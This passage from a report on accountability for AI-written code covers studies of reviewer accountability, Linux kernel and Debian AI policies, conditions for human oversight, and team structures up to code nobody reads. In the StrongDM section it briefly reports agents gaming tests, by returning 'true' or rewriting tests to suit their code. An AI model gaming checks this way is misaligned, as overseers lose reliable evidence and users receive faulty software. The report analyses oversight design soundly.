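Accountability also helped in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. They got advice from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

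Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots are also already responsible for everyone on board whenever they fly, so an experimenter's instructions may not add much. Being told they are accountable might also add little for a lead engineer who has already spent several nights repairing a payment service.

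Careful checking takes time. In an experiment on routine error-checking, *Redundant Systems* found that accountability could increase both accuracy and time spent. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), forty people worked with an AI agent, and they also took longer if they expected to have to justify their strategy. Making the shop's reviewers more accountable therefore conflicts with expecting them to approve as many changes as before.

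*Redundant Systems* also found that a second checker can strengthen or obscure a person's accountability, depending on that checker's status. A reviewer who sees the automated review as the real check may feel that their own approval is a formality.

None of these experiments involved code. In a thesis on people who work with automation, Wilkins considers it unclear whether the older findings on accountability apply to today's systems. The experiments give the shop a reason to try holding reviewers accountable for missed faults, but no way to predict how many more faults reviewers would find.

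### Owning code on paper

Companies often give one person lasting responsibility for part of a system. The best-known evidence for this practice is *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011), a study of Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, the study measured the share of changes made by the most active developer and counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes. Components with more minor contributors had more failures, even after controlling for size, complexity and the amount of change. The paper recommends reviewing minor contributors' changes more closely.

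This is a correlation, and outsiders may come to a component to fix problems it already has. But the usual explanation, that people make fewer mistakes in code they know well, is plausible.

In 2011, the developer who had made most of the changes to a component almost certainly knew it well, but that no longer follows when an agent can write the changes. Suppose an agent writes 95 of the next 100 changes to the payment service and the lead submits them all. By the measure used for Windows, the lead's ownership is extremely high, though the lead may have read only a third of the code. If strong ownership prevented failures because owners knew their code, the lead's name on 95 changes can't give the shop the same protection. The shop would learn more about how well the lead knows the code by asking the lead to explain one of those changes.

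### Reviewers who answer to each other

Colleagues can hold an engineer to account long before anything fails. Adam Alami and colleagues studied this through 16 interviews and focus groups that simulated code reviews. Rahman and colleagues report that the study found peer review can turn one person's responsibility for a change into the team's. Both the author and the reviewer have reason to be careful, because the reviewer will see careless work, the author will remember a careless approval, and they may swap roles the next week.

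An AI reviewer may find more faults than a colleague would, but it and the author have no reputation to protect with each other. Alami and colleagues concluded that using a language model as the reviewer undermines the mutual accountability that peer review depends on.

Arguably, this is partly an advantage. Gerald Weinberg wanted programmers to stop treating faults in their code as personal failings, and an AI reviewer makes that easier. Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, interviewed 20 engineers about reviews of their own code by colleagues and by ChatGPT. The engineers seemed to find the AI's criticism less emotionally taxing, though its first reviews took more mental effort because they were long and sometimes missed the context. Someone who doesn't feel attacked may admit a mistake more quickly but may also feel less pressure to avoid it. Both studies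 relied heavily on what engineers said about their reactions, so they can't show which effect matters more for the finished code.

The shop could have the AI review every change first and a colleague review the important ones afterwards. The author would then correct most small mistakes in private but still have to defend the design to the colleague.

Developers expect something like this to become normal. For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), Dorner, Thode and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. Asked about the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on review and 23% expected to spend less. Many thought AI would handle the routine checks, and one expected people to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. Dorner and colleagues point out that people would remain formally accountable while tools that can't bear responsibility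 do part of the judging.

### What reviewers want from the person behind a change

Mutual accountability also weakens when an agent writes the code. A reviewer can question the person who instructed the agent, but that person may never have looked at the line in question.

Reviewers seem to worry about who answers for a change the assistant made. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people, and 61.1% wanted more evidence for AI-written changes. The survey also asked what would most often make respondents stop reviewing and what information they would most like to have at the start.

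| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop if ownership were unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Would stop if tests were missing or weak | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Would stop at complicated logic they couldn't confidently follow | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| Want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Want a named person to maintain it | 13.8% | 12.6% |

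The technical reasons for stopping hardly changed, while unclear ownership became twice as common, though still much less common than missing tests. The last two rows suggest that respondents wanted more than a name. About as many as before wanted a named maintainer, but twice as many wanted someone to say, in the survey's words, "I can explain and maintain this change."

Respondents also seemed to expect less from a conversation about AI-written code. To verify complicated logic, 71% would ask the author of a human-written change to clarify it, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted an AI. To decide whether they had checked enough to approve a change, 55% relied mainly on their own reasoning about the critical cases if AI had written it, compared with 29% if a person had. Tests were the main basis for 24% of respondents when AI had written the change and 41% when a person had.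 If reviewers do what they say, they are taking over some of the explaining that authors used to do.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the same researchers examined who bears that burden. The two papers report identical recruitment and response figures, so the 239 respondents are apparently the same people, and the second paper can't count as independent support for the first. Of these respondents, 78% said that the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Before starting to review an AI-written change, 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it, and 65% were more likely to postpone or skip one with a vague, generic description.

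Respondents were asked about the effort that authors put in. In 57% of the 128 usable answers, they said in effect that they would give more time to an author who had visibly made an effort, and in 43% they described frustration at having work passed on to them. One complained of a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour", which is a net loss of fifty minutes for the team.

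Some reviewers said they had also stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. That is a reasonable way to save time, but a beginner who did understand the code might then get a checklist when they needed an explanation. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting a careless AI-written change, 56% of respondents would ask the newcomer to demonstrate that they understood it before reviewing the change. This lets the beginner show that they have done the work, and takes much less of the reviewer's time than a full review.

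Both papers record what people say they do. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes, which may have encouraged them to report a difference. Their answers are also in tension with the many silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied. A reviewer may sincerely want every change to have a responsible owner and still, after reviewing many changes in a day, approve one without asking who owns it.

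### What an approval records

A careful reviewer can also have trouble proving afterwards that they were careful. If one engineer spends forty minutes on the refund code and another clicks the button after ten seconds, both can leave exactly the same approval. Treude suggested tying responsibility to particular records that a team creates as it works, so that nobody has to reconstruct it after a failure. Farrag and Saber developed this idea into a map of nine events, from giving an agent a task to putting its code into use. At each event, they look for answers to five questions. In the shop, the answers for the merge of the refund feature might look like this:

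| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | The lead and two other engineers may merge changes to the payment service |
| Who acted, and under whose name? | One of those engineers merged code that an agent had written |
| Who has to check, and does anything force them to? | A person must approve before the system allows the merge |
| Who bears the consequences under the provider's terms? | The shop |
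| What record remains? | An approval with a name and a time |

Everything seems to be in order, but none of these answers shows whether anyone considered what would happen if the bank replied late.

Farrag and Saber applied the map to four coding agents by comparing their documentation with their makers' contracts. The contracts made users responsible for checking the output, but the documentation described no record that a user had done so. Two of the products required a person to take some action at the merge, and one only gave advice. The fourth could have an agent approve changes below a risk level the customer had set.

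The terms for the coding tool Cursor make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that evaluates them itself and records the result as an approval. A team could therefore meet a rule that every change needs an approval without any person having evaluated the code. The team's rule should require that a person check every change.

The study covers published documents, not what teams do with the tools. Claims that something is missing from a large set of documents are also hard to confirm. Other readers checked eight such claims in the study and refuted five, and Farrag and Saber then revised the paper.

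For important changes, the shop could add the missing record by asking reviewers to write a sentence or two with their approval. One might write, "I checked that a late reply from the bank can't cause a second refund. I didn't check the support screen." The second sentence is as useful as the first, because the lead learns from it where nobody has looked. An agent could write such a note for a reviewer who hadn't read anything, so the lead should occasionally ask reviewers to talk through what they checked.

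### Rules at the Linux kernel and Debian

Large open-source projects have had to decide who answers for AI-written code from contributors they may never have met. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

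Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already had to add a line beginning "Signed-off-by" to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* adapts this procedure by forbidding AI agents to add the line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

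Developers of Debian, an operating system built mostly on Linux, voted in August 2026 on how to treat AI-assisted contributions. They chose among eight proposals, including a complete ban. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that the winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI tools. The ban lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144.

| | Linux kernel | Debian |
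|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The person who submits the change | The contributor who submits the change |
| What that person must do first | Review all AI-generated code and make sure it complies with the licence | Understand, review and test the AI's output, and modify it where appropriate |
| How they accept responsibility | By adding their own sign-off | By submitting the work |
| Disclosure of AI use | The version released with Linux 7.0 asked for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model | Encouraged but not required |
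| Limit on automation | An assistant that finds and fixes bugs must never send anything itself | Large automated changes need prior discussion and a human who remains accountable |

The two projects agree on who answers for the code and differ mainly on disclosure. Debian's developers voted 203 to 148 for the winning text over a similar proposal that told contributors to disclose substantial AI use. An "Assisted-by" line helps a project learn where AI-written code ends up. But such a label hasn't been shown to help reviewers find more faults, so Debian may not have lost much protection by making disclosure optional.

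The Linux kernel's instructions for bug fixes require an assistant to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, and to say explicitly if it couldn't build or test the fix. The kernel documentation explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. These requirements move some of the checking back to the person using the assistant, who can usually do it with less effort.

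Neither project can see whether a contributor has read the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who had pressed for a written kernel policy, promised to document the consensus but did not commit to enforcing it. A maintainer can still ask a contributor hard questions and refuse the change if the answers are poor.

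Companies have more ways to enforce a rule than volunteer projects do, because they control their engineers' permissions and time. OpenAI's guide for managers leaves the merge to engineers, but it is advice to other companies, not a sign-off rule. A company that wants such a rule could copy the kernel's division of labour, in which the assistant prepares the change and a person signs and sends it. But it is also easier for a company than for a volunteer project to overload the person who signs.

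### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it.

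One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

An engineer who has to approve sixty agent-written changes a week could be in a similar position. Eight hours of review time leaves eight minutes for each change, and a careful reading may take half an hour. If the forty-third change contains the double refund, the engineer will be on record as having approved it, probably with no mention that a manager had set the number of changes or that reading them all would have taken thirty hours.

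Someone should still be accountable. If the shop took the engineer's name off the change, customers would still be refunded twice, and no particular person would have a reason to prevent it. Farrag and Saber cite Romanchuk and Bondar's work on a "responsibility vacuum", in which a decision gets made but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to judge it. A company can create this vacuum just as easily with a name on every change as without one.

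A better reply to Elish is that responsibility has to come with the means to exercise it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, requiring organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the job. Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act classes coding agents as high-risk, so the rule probably doesn't bind the shop. It is still a sensible standard for a lead engineer, who needs at least time, knowledge and the power to refuse.

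Time is the easiest to check. The shop can divide the lead's review hours by the number of changes that carry the lead's name. If that leaves only eight minutes per change, the shop can make fewer changes, add a reviewer, or openly decide to let low-risk changes through without human review. Whoever makes that last decision should answer for the faults that get through.

To test the lead's knowledge of the service, someone can pick a recent change and ask what would happen if the bank replied late. The lead may look at the code but not ask the assistant. Leads should expect to fail this test occasionally, and a lead who often fails it needs time to study the service before approving more changes to it.

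Whether engineers have the power to refuse a change is harder to establish, because nearly every company will say they do. What happened the last time a lead rejected a change on release day is better evidence. If the release waited, the engineers do have that power. A manager who merged the change anyway took over the decision and should also take responsibility for it.

These conditions don't excuse an engineer who had an hour to read the refund code, knew the service well, and could have refused the change, but approved it in ten seconds. That engineer should answer for the double refunds. If another engineer approved the same code in ten seconds because fifty more changes were due that afternoon, the finance director should also ask who set the schedule.

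## Role structures in use and what each leaves to the lead

How a team divides its work largely determines whether a lead engineer has the time, knowledge and power to answer for a change. Teams now divide it in roughly four ways, and one company often uses several at once.

| Structure | Who fixes the interfaces | What the lead sees, and when | Who can stop a change | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
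| Lead-written: the lead writes and the assistant helps | The lead, while coding | Every line, as it appears | The lead | The lead runs out of hours |
| Lead-designed: the lead sets the design and assistants build it | The lead, before the code exists | The plan, then any change that affects it | The lead and automated checks | Code drifts wherever no rule applies |
| Lead-reviewed: assistants design and build, and the lead reviews | The assistant, while coding | The finished change, before the merge | The lead, given time to read it | The lead approves a design that nobody chose |
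| Unread: no person reads the code | The assistant, except where people have set rules | Test results before release and faults after it | Tests, automated reviewers, and anyone who can switch the feature off | Nobody thought of the test that was needed |

### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For a lead engineer, these amount to the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough time, and a reason to care. Self-control is broader than time, since a tired reviewer can lack it even with plenty of time, but the choice of structure affects time most.

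A lead needs all four at once. The online shop's lead might be able to block any change to the payment service, but that power is useless if the lead only sees a message that the tests passed.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they required people to do things the available evidence suggests people can't do well, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies still made flawed algorithms look acceptable, because a person was officially in charge. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they rely on it. A software team can meet that standard more easily than most government offices, because it can plant faults in its own code and count how many its reviewers find.

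### When the lead writes the code

Having the lead write the code meets three of the conditions almost automatically. The lead sees every line, can delete any line, and will have to maintain the result. The assistant answers questions and looks for faults, much like the copilot in Brooks's surgical team.

Many programmers still seem to work roughly this way. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn.

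The share of code that AI writes doesn't show who settled the design, though. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. That figure rules out unread, unsupervised work for most changes, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three structures, because steering could mean specifying every interface or just telling an agent to fix a failing test.

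Anthropic's Claude Code keeps people close to the work in another way. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes it as read-only by default, needing the user's approval to act. This gives the user both access to the work and power over it at every step, but someone who has approved many harmless commands may not read the next one very carefully.

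Lead-written code is weak on the fourth condition, time. A team at OpenAI estimated that building a product entirely with agents took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Even if the true saving is much smaller, few companies will let a lead write a whole payment service by hand, though they may still let the lead write the few dozen lines that define a refund.

### When the lead sets the design

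OpenAI's guide for engineering managers recommends something close to lead-designed code. For each stage of the work, it lists what engineers should delegate, review and own. Agents write the first version of a well-specified feature. Engineers own the architecture, new abstractions, changes that cut across the system, and requirements that are still ambiguous.

One of the guide's examples shows how easily that ownership could be lost. At the company CloudWalk, product managers, designers and operators use OpenAI's Codex agent alongside engineers, and can turn a specification into a fraud rule or a complete small service within minutes. This helps people who used to wait weeks for a programmer. But unless somebody has decided who may add a service, the architecture will depend on which services people happen to add.

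The OpenAI team that estimated the tenfold saving used automated rules to keep control of its design. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and let Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

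The engineers divided each business area into fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and specified which layers could depend on which. Each area uses shared functions, such as logging in, through a single interface. Custom programs block any change that breaks these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. Within these rules, agents can choose how to write the code. For example, the team requires agents to check the format of incoming data but doesn't specify which library to use.

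Lopopolo says companies usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team with agents needs it early. It also suits a lead with little time. At the shop, a rule that only the payment service may access payment records takes an afternoon to set up and then applies to every change, whether or not the lead is available.

The engineers had to put their decisions where agents could find them. One long instruction file didn't work, because it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. A design the team had agreed on in a chat thread had no effect on the agents until somebody added it to the repository.

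Even so, the code drifted because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including poor ones. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up. The engineers then wrote down more of their preferences as rules and had agents look for violations and propose small repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the architecture will stay over several years.

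Some open-source maintainers want to move the lead's attention earlier still, so they ask contributors to send the prompt they would give an agent instead of the code. Latent Space's *RIP Pull Requests* gives their reasons: a prompt can't conflict with other people's changes, correcting a prompt is easier than reading code, and it's harder to hide something malicious in a prompt. But a prompt that just asks for a refund button leaves the same decisions open as the support staff's original request. The work would count as lead-designed only if the lead added the missing decisions before running the prompt.

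### When the lead sees only finished changes

If nobody settles the design in advance, the assistant does so while it writes the code, and the lead first sees the design in a pull request. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud, describes one such request, an enormous one that followed days of work on a large feature and included a rewritten dashboard. Boonstra says the team's bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it.

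Lead-reviewed code formally leaves the lead in full control, since nothing can merge without approval. The lead can see all the code but not which designs the agent passed over, and rejecting a finished feature the day before a release takes more nerve than changing a line in a plan. The biggest problem is finding time to review. Adding an automated reviewer may not solve this. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

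Reviewing code looks like a doubtful substitute for writing some of it when a lead wants to learn the system. In the same survey, half of those who could compare said that code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches to coding, and 28% disagreed, though that question wasn't about learning how a particular system works.

Teams can also drift from having the lead review code to having nobody read it, without clearly deciding to. The falling share of human review at the company that He and colleagues studied suggests this. A manager there who asked how the company checked its code might have heard the same answer in 2025 and 2026, even though that share had fallen.

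### A workflow that sorts changes by risk

Better tools could help a reviewer decide where to look. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, from Lund University and the toolmaker JetBrains, designed such a tool with 17 practitioners who had reviewed AI-written changes spanning several files. In the first workshop, the participants wrote down 64 problems, grouped them, and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes, and lack of control received the other five.

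The researchers took this to mean that an agent presents all its code with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell which parts deserve attention and feel they have to read everything. Reviewers needed a way to match their effort to the risk. Seven of the participants came back to sketch a solution, which has three levels:

- **Overview.** The reviewer sees diagrams of how the change affects the architecture and the flow of data, together with an AI-written tour of the reasoning. Another view shows how much computing the agent spent on each part, which might reveal a part it neglected.
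- **File analysis.** The tool marks files and lines as riskier if the project has rarely changed them before. An AI "judge" puts a red, yellow or green light on possible problems. A "security cage" limits what the agent can do on the reviewer's computer.
- **Code snippets.** The tool splits the change into the smallest pieces that can be applied without breaking the program, and links each piece to the part of the request it came from.

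For the shop's refund feature, the overview might show at once that a report was reading the payment table directly. Change history would be less reliable. It would correctly flag an edit to the payment record, whose format rarely changes, but the refund function is new and has no history. The judge is also a language model, so it may share the author's blind spots. The researchers think it is still useful for directing attention, provided the tool presents its verdicts as uncertain.

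An online survey evaluated the design by showing an animated demonstration of a partly interactive prototype with prepared AI output. Of the 97 responses, 54 were discarded because they appeared to come from language models. The remaining 43 respondents gave the overview an average of 3.50 out of 5, the file analysis 3.69 and the code snippets 3.91. About 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall review effort, and 52% expected it to take less effort to judge whether code was trustworthy. Several didn't see the point of the security cage, because teams normally set such limits when they configure the agent.

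The evidence shows that experienced reviewers like the idea, though 35% of the survey respondents had taken part in one of the earlier workshops. Nobody in the survey reviewed any code with the tool, so the study can't show whether reviewers would find more faults or whether a green light would make them stop reading. Green's standard would require testing this before a team relied on the tool.

Review tools can also give only limited help with design authority. Participants most often mentioned broken code and code that didn't match what they had intended. The researchers set these two problems aside as better dealt with while the agent is writing. That seems right, and it is a reason to settle the design before there is anything to review.

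### When nobody reads the code

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets two rules, that humans must not write code and that "code must not be reviewed by humans." Justin McCarthy co-founded StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, and started a three-person AI team there in July 2025. Willison (2026) identifies the team's approach with what Dan Shapiro calls the Dark Factory, after factories that need no lights because nobody works in them.

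StrongDM says its people define what the system should do, the situations it has to handle and the constraints that matter. Agents then write code, test it and revise it until it passes.

The team had to change its tests before this worked, because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always answers "true", or could rewrite the test to suit its code. The team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the code. McCarthy compares them to the data that researchers hold back from training so they can test a model on something it hasn't seen. The team now estimates "satisfaction", the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, rather than checking only whether every test passed. It often has a language model judge the runs.

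To run so many scenarios, the team built working copies of outside services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. A copy of the shop's bank could have delayed ten thousand replies overnight, which would very probably have exposed the double refunds.

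But somebody would first have to think of a late reply. If the agent that built the copy of the bank assumed that no answer means no refund, every scenario could pass. An average can also hide serious faults. A satisfaction score of 97% could mean that 3% of users see a crooked button or that 3% are refunded twice.

In this structure the lead keeps the first part of design authority, the right to say what a system is for. The agents decide how to divide the system and connect its parts, except where a constraint covers those choices. The lead has plenty of power, since changing a scenario changes what counts as finished, and has far more time than a reviewer would. But the lead can't see faults that the scenarios don't reveal.

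It also becomes harder to tell who should answer for a fault. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work, and that at StrongDM nobody did. It also says that no human wrote the tests, which may be an overstatement, since people there define the scenarios. Whoever chose the scenarios could reasonably answer for leaving one out, but nobody could explain the code without first reading it or asking an agent.

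The approach is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI computing has room to improve. At that rate, three engineers working 250 days a year would spend $750,000 annually, enough to pay for several human reviewers in most places.

On Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, the lead designs the architecture and most of the code goes unread. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Agents review each other's work, often merge their own changes, and ask for a person only when a decision needs judgment. This depends on the agent recognizing such a decision. In the shop's case, the agent that stored refunds in dollars didn't recognize that it was making a choice, so it would have had no reason to ask.

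The team lets most changes through with few checks because mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where output is low, but the harm a failure can do probably matters more than the level of output. A fault in an internal product annoys colleagues until an agent fixes it, whereas a fault in refund code might send money to forty customers, and fixing the code won't bring that money back.

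OpenAI has no single role structure. Its guide for managers still leaves the merge to engineers. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes engineers who plan and design with agents while people stay fully accountable for every line. Lopopolo's account appeared only two months later. A manager who wants to copy OpenAI needs to know which team they are copying and what that team's software could damage.

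### The case for ending human review

In July 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a popular book on writing readable code, said he had stopped reading the code his agents write. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes his post, which says this was the only way to take advantage of the agents' productivity. He surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and quality measures. One was mutation testing, which inserts small faults into a program to check whether the tests detect them. Martin said these constraints gave him very high confidence in the code.

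Seemann reports that by October Martin had "walked back on his harness use". A harness is the set of tests, rules and tools around an agent. Seemann doesn't say what changed, and Martin may not have gone back to reading code, since he could have given up the constraints for other reasons. Both posts describe one programmer's experience over a few months, and there is a better case for ending human review than the one they provide.

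At a careful 200 lines an hour, reading the million lines that Lopopolo's team produced would take 5,000 hours, about twice what three full-time engineers work in five months. If OpenAI had required a person to read everything, the team would have had to slow down drastically or approve code it hadn't read. By Green's argument, approving unread code is worse than having no rule, because it makes unchecked code look checked.

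Seemann's first reaction to Martin's post was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but he then recalled how many faults people miss in code they have read. He argues that agents should be compared with the process people actually follow, just as self-driving cars should be compared with human drivers. He thinks nothing in principle stops agents from reaching that level, though he doesn't claim that they have done so yet.

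Tests also accumulate, because once the shop has a scenario for a late bank reply, it can run it on every later change. A reviewer who has learned to check for late replies may be tired next month or working somewhere else next year. An hour spent writing a good scenario can protect a thousand changes, compared with one or two for an hour of reading. If the shop can also spot a fault within minutes and switch the feature off, it may lose less by releasing quickly than by making customers wait for a review.

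This is convincing for a prototype or a button on the support screen, but much less so for the payment service, mainly because tests cover only what somebody thought of. Seemann calls the missing test the most common mistake even among programmers who write their tests first. A person reading the refund code might notice the line that resends requests and wonder how the bank will respond. Someone has to think of such cases, whether by reading code, writing scenarios or studying past failures, and a lead who never looks at the code loses one way of finding them.

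Some faults also can't be corrected afterwards. Seemann separates errors that a company can fix with an apology or compensation from those that destroy a spacecraft or give a patient a fatal dose of radiation. Refund errors mostly belong in the first group, but one that ran all weekend could cost the shop more than it can afford. Maintainability defects usually pass every test. The Fridays Lopopolo's team spent cleaning up suggest that these defects build up quickly, although agents now do much of the cleaning.

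Ending review doesn't end accountability either. Seemann imagines a judge telling a developer that the court can't send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. He expects people to take that risk anyway. He compares this to Denmark, which approved Tesla's driver-assistance system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible.

By contrast, Newman and colleagues report that OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, requires human review of every pull request. The figures from Lopopolo's team make that rule hard to defend for a team whose agents write most of the code, unless it hires many more reviewers or makes fewer changes. But they don't show that people should stop reviewing code altogether. *Harness Engineering*, a martinfowler.com commentary on Lopopolo's account, more usefully argues that a good harness should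 direct human input to where it matters most and doesn't have to eliminate it.

### One week with six hours and 40 changes

Suppose the shop's lead has six hours a week for design and review, and agents submit 40 changes. If the lead spends all six hours on review and divides them equally, each change gets nine minutes and no time is left for design. At 200 lines an hour, nine minutes is enough to read 30 lines, about half the 61 in the median pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied.

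The lead could instead divide the week like this:

| Work | Number | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design decisions, before the code exists | 4 | 45 | 3 hours |
| High-risk changes | 5 | 30 | 2½ hours |
| Random audits of routine changes | 2 | 15 | ½ hour |

One week's design decisions might be the format of a refund entry, what the service does when the bank doesn't respond, which programs may read payment records, and how long after a sale a refund is allowed. Forty-five minutes is enough to question an agent about the alternatives and record a choice and the reasons for it. It may not be enough to consult the accountant, so some decisions will have to wait a week.

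The five high-risk changes move money, alter an interface or edit the automated checks. The shop should identify them with a fixed rule, such as which folders a change touches, because an agent that misunderstood the bank would probably also misjudge the risk. Half an hour of review covers about 100 lines, so the agent has to keep these changes small.

That leaves 35 routine changes. With two audits a week, each has a 2 in 35 (5.7%) chance of being read. The other 33 merge after automated checks alone. The shop should record them as unread, because an approval from the lead would give the finance director the false impression that the lead had read them.

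Whether this catches more serious defects than nine minutes each depends on how well the shop predicts where they are. Assume that half an hour of reading catches 50% of the serious defects in a change, and that shorter readings catch proportionally fewer, so 25% in 15 minutes and 15% in nine. Let *s* be the share of all serious defects that are in the five high-risk changes. The plan then catches

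0.5*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.057 × 0.25

If three-quarters of the serious defects are in those five changes (*s* = 0.75), the lead catches about 38% of the total, compared with 15% if every change gets nine minutes. The plan catches more than the equal split as long as *s* is above roughly 28%. If the shop picks out risky changes no better than chance, the five changes contain only an eighth of the defects, and the plan catches 7.5%, half as many as the equal split.

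The result also depends on the assumption about short readings. A reviewer may find the most obvious faults in the first few minutes, so a nine-minute reading might catch 30% of serious defects. The high-risk group would then have to contain about 59% of serious defects for the plan to do better. These figures leave out the faults that the lead prevents during the three hours spent on design. Preventing them is probably the plan's biggest advantage and the hardest to measure.

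The audits contribute almost nothing to the 38%. They are for checking whether the routine changes really are routine. If 10% of those changes have a serious problem and the lead always spots it, the lead has an 88% chance of finding at least one in 20 audits over ten weeks. If only 1% have a problem, the chance is 18%. Both figures would be lower with a more realistic detection rate, so a clean record should reassure the lead only a little. Finding a serious problem is a good reason to change the rule that classified the change as routine.

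The plan combines several structures. The lead designs the most important parts, reviews the changes most likely to do harm, and leaves the rest mostly unread. For the payment service, this gives the lead access and enough time to use it. The lead also has a reason to care, because they get called late at night when refunds go wrong.

A week with eight high-risk changes tests the lead's power. Splitting the two and a half hours of review time evenly would leave less than 19 minutes for each change. The lead should review five properly and hold the other three until the following week, even if one of them is due for release on Friday. If the lead's manager won't allow that, the manager can move an hour and a half of the lead's other work to someone else or take responsibility for releasing the three changes unread.
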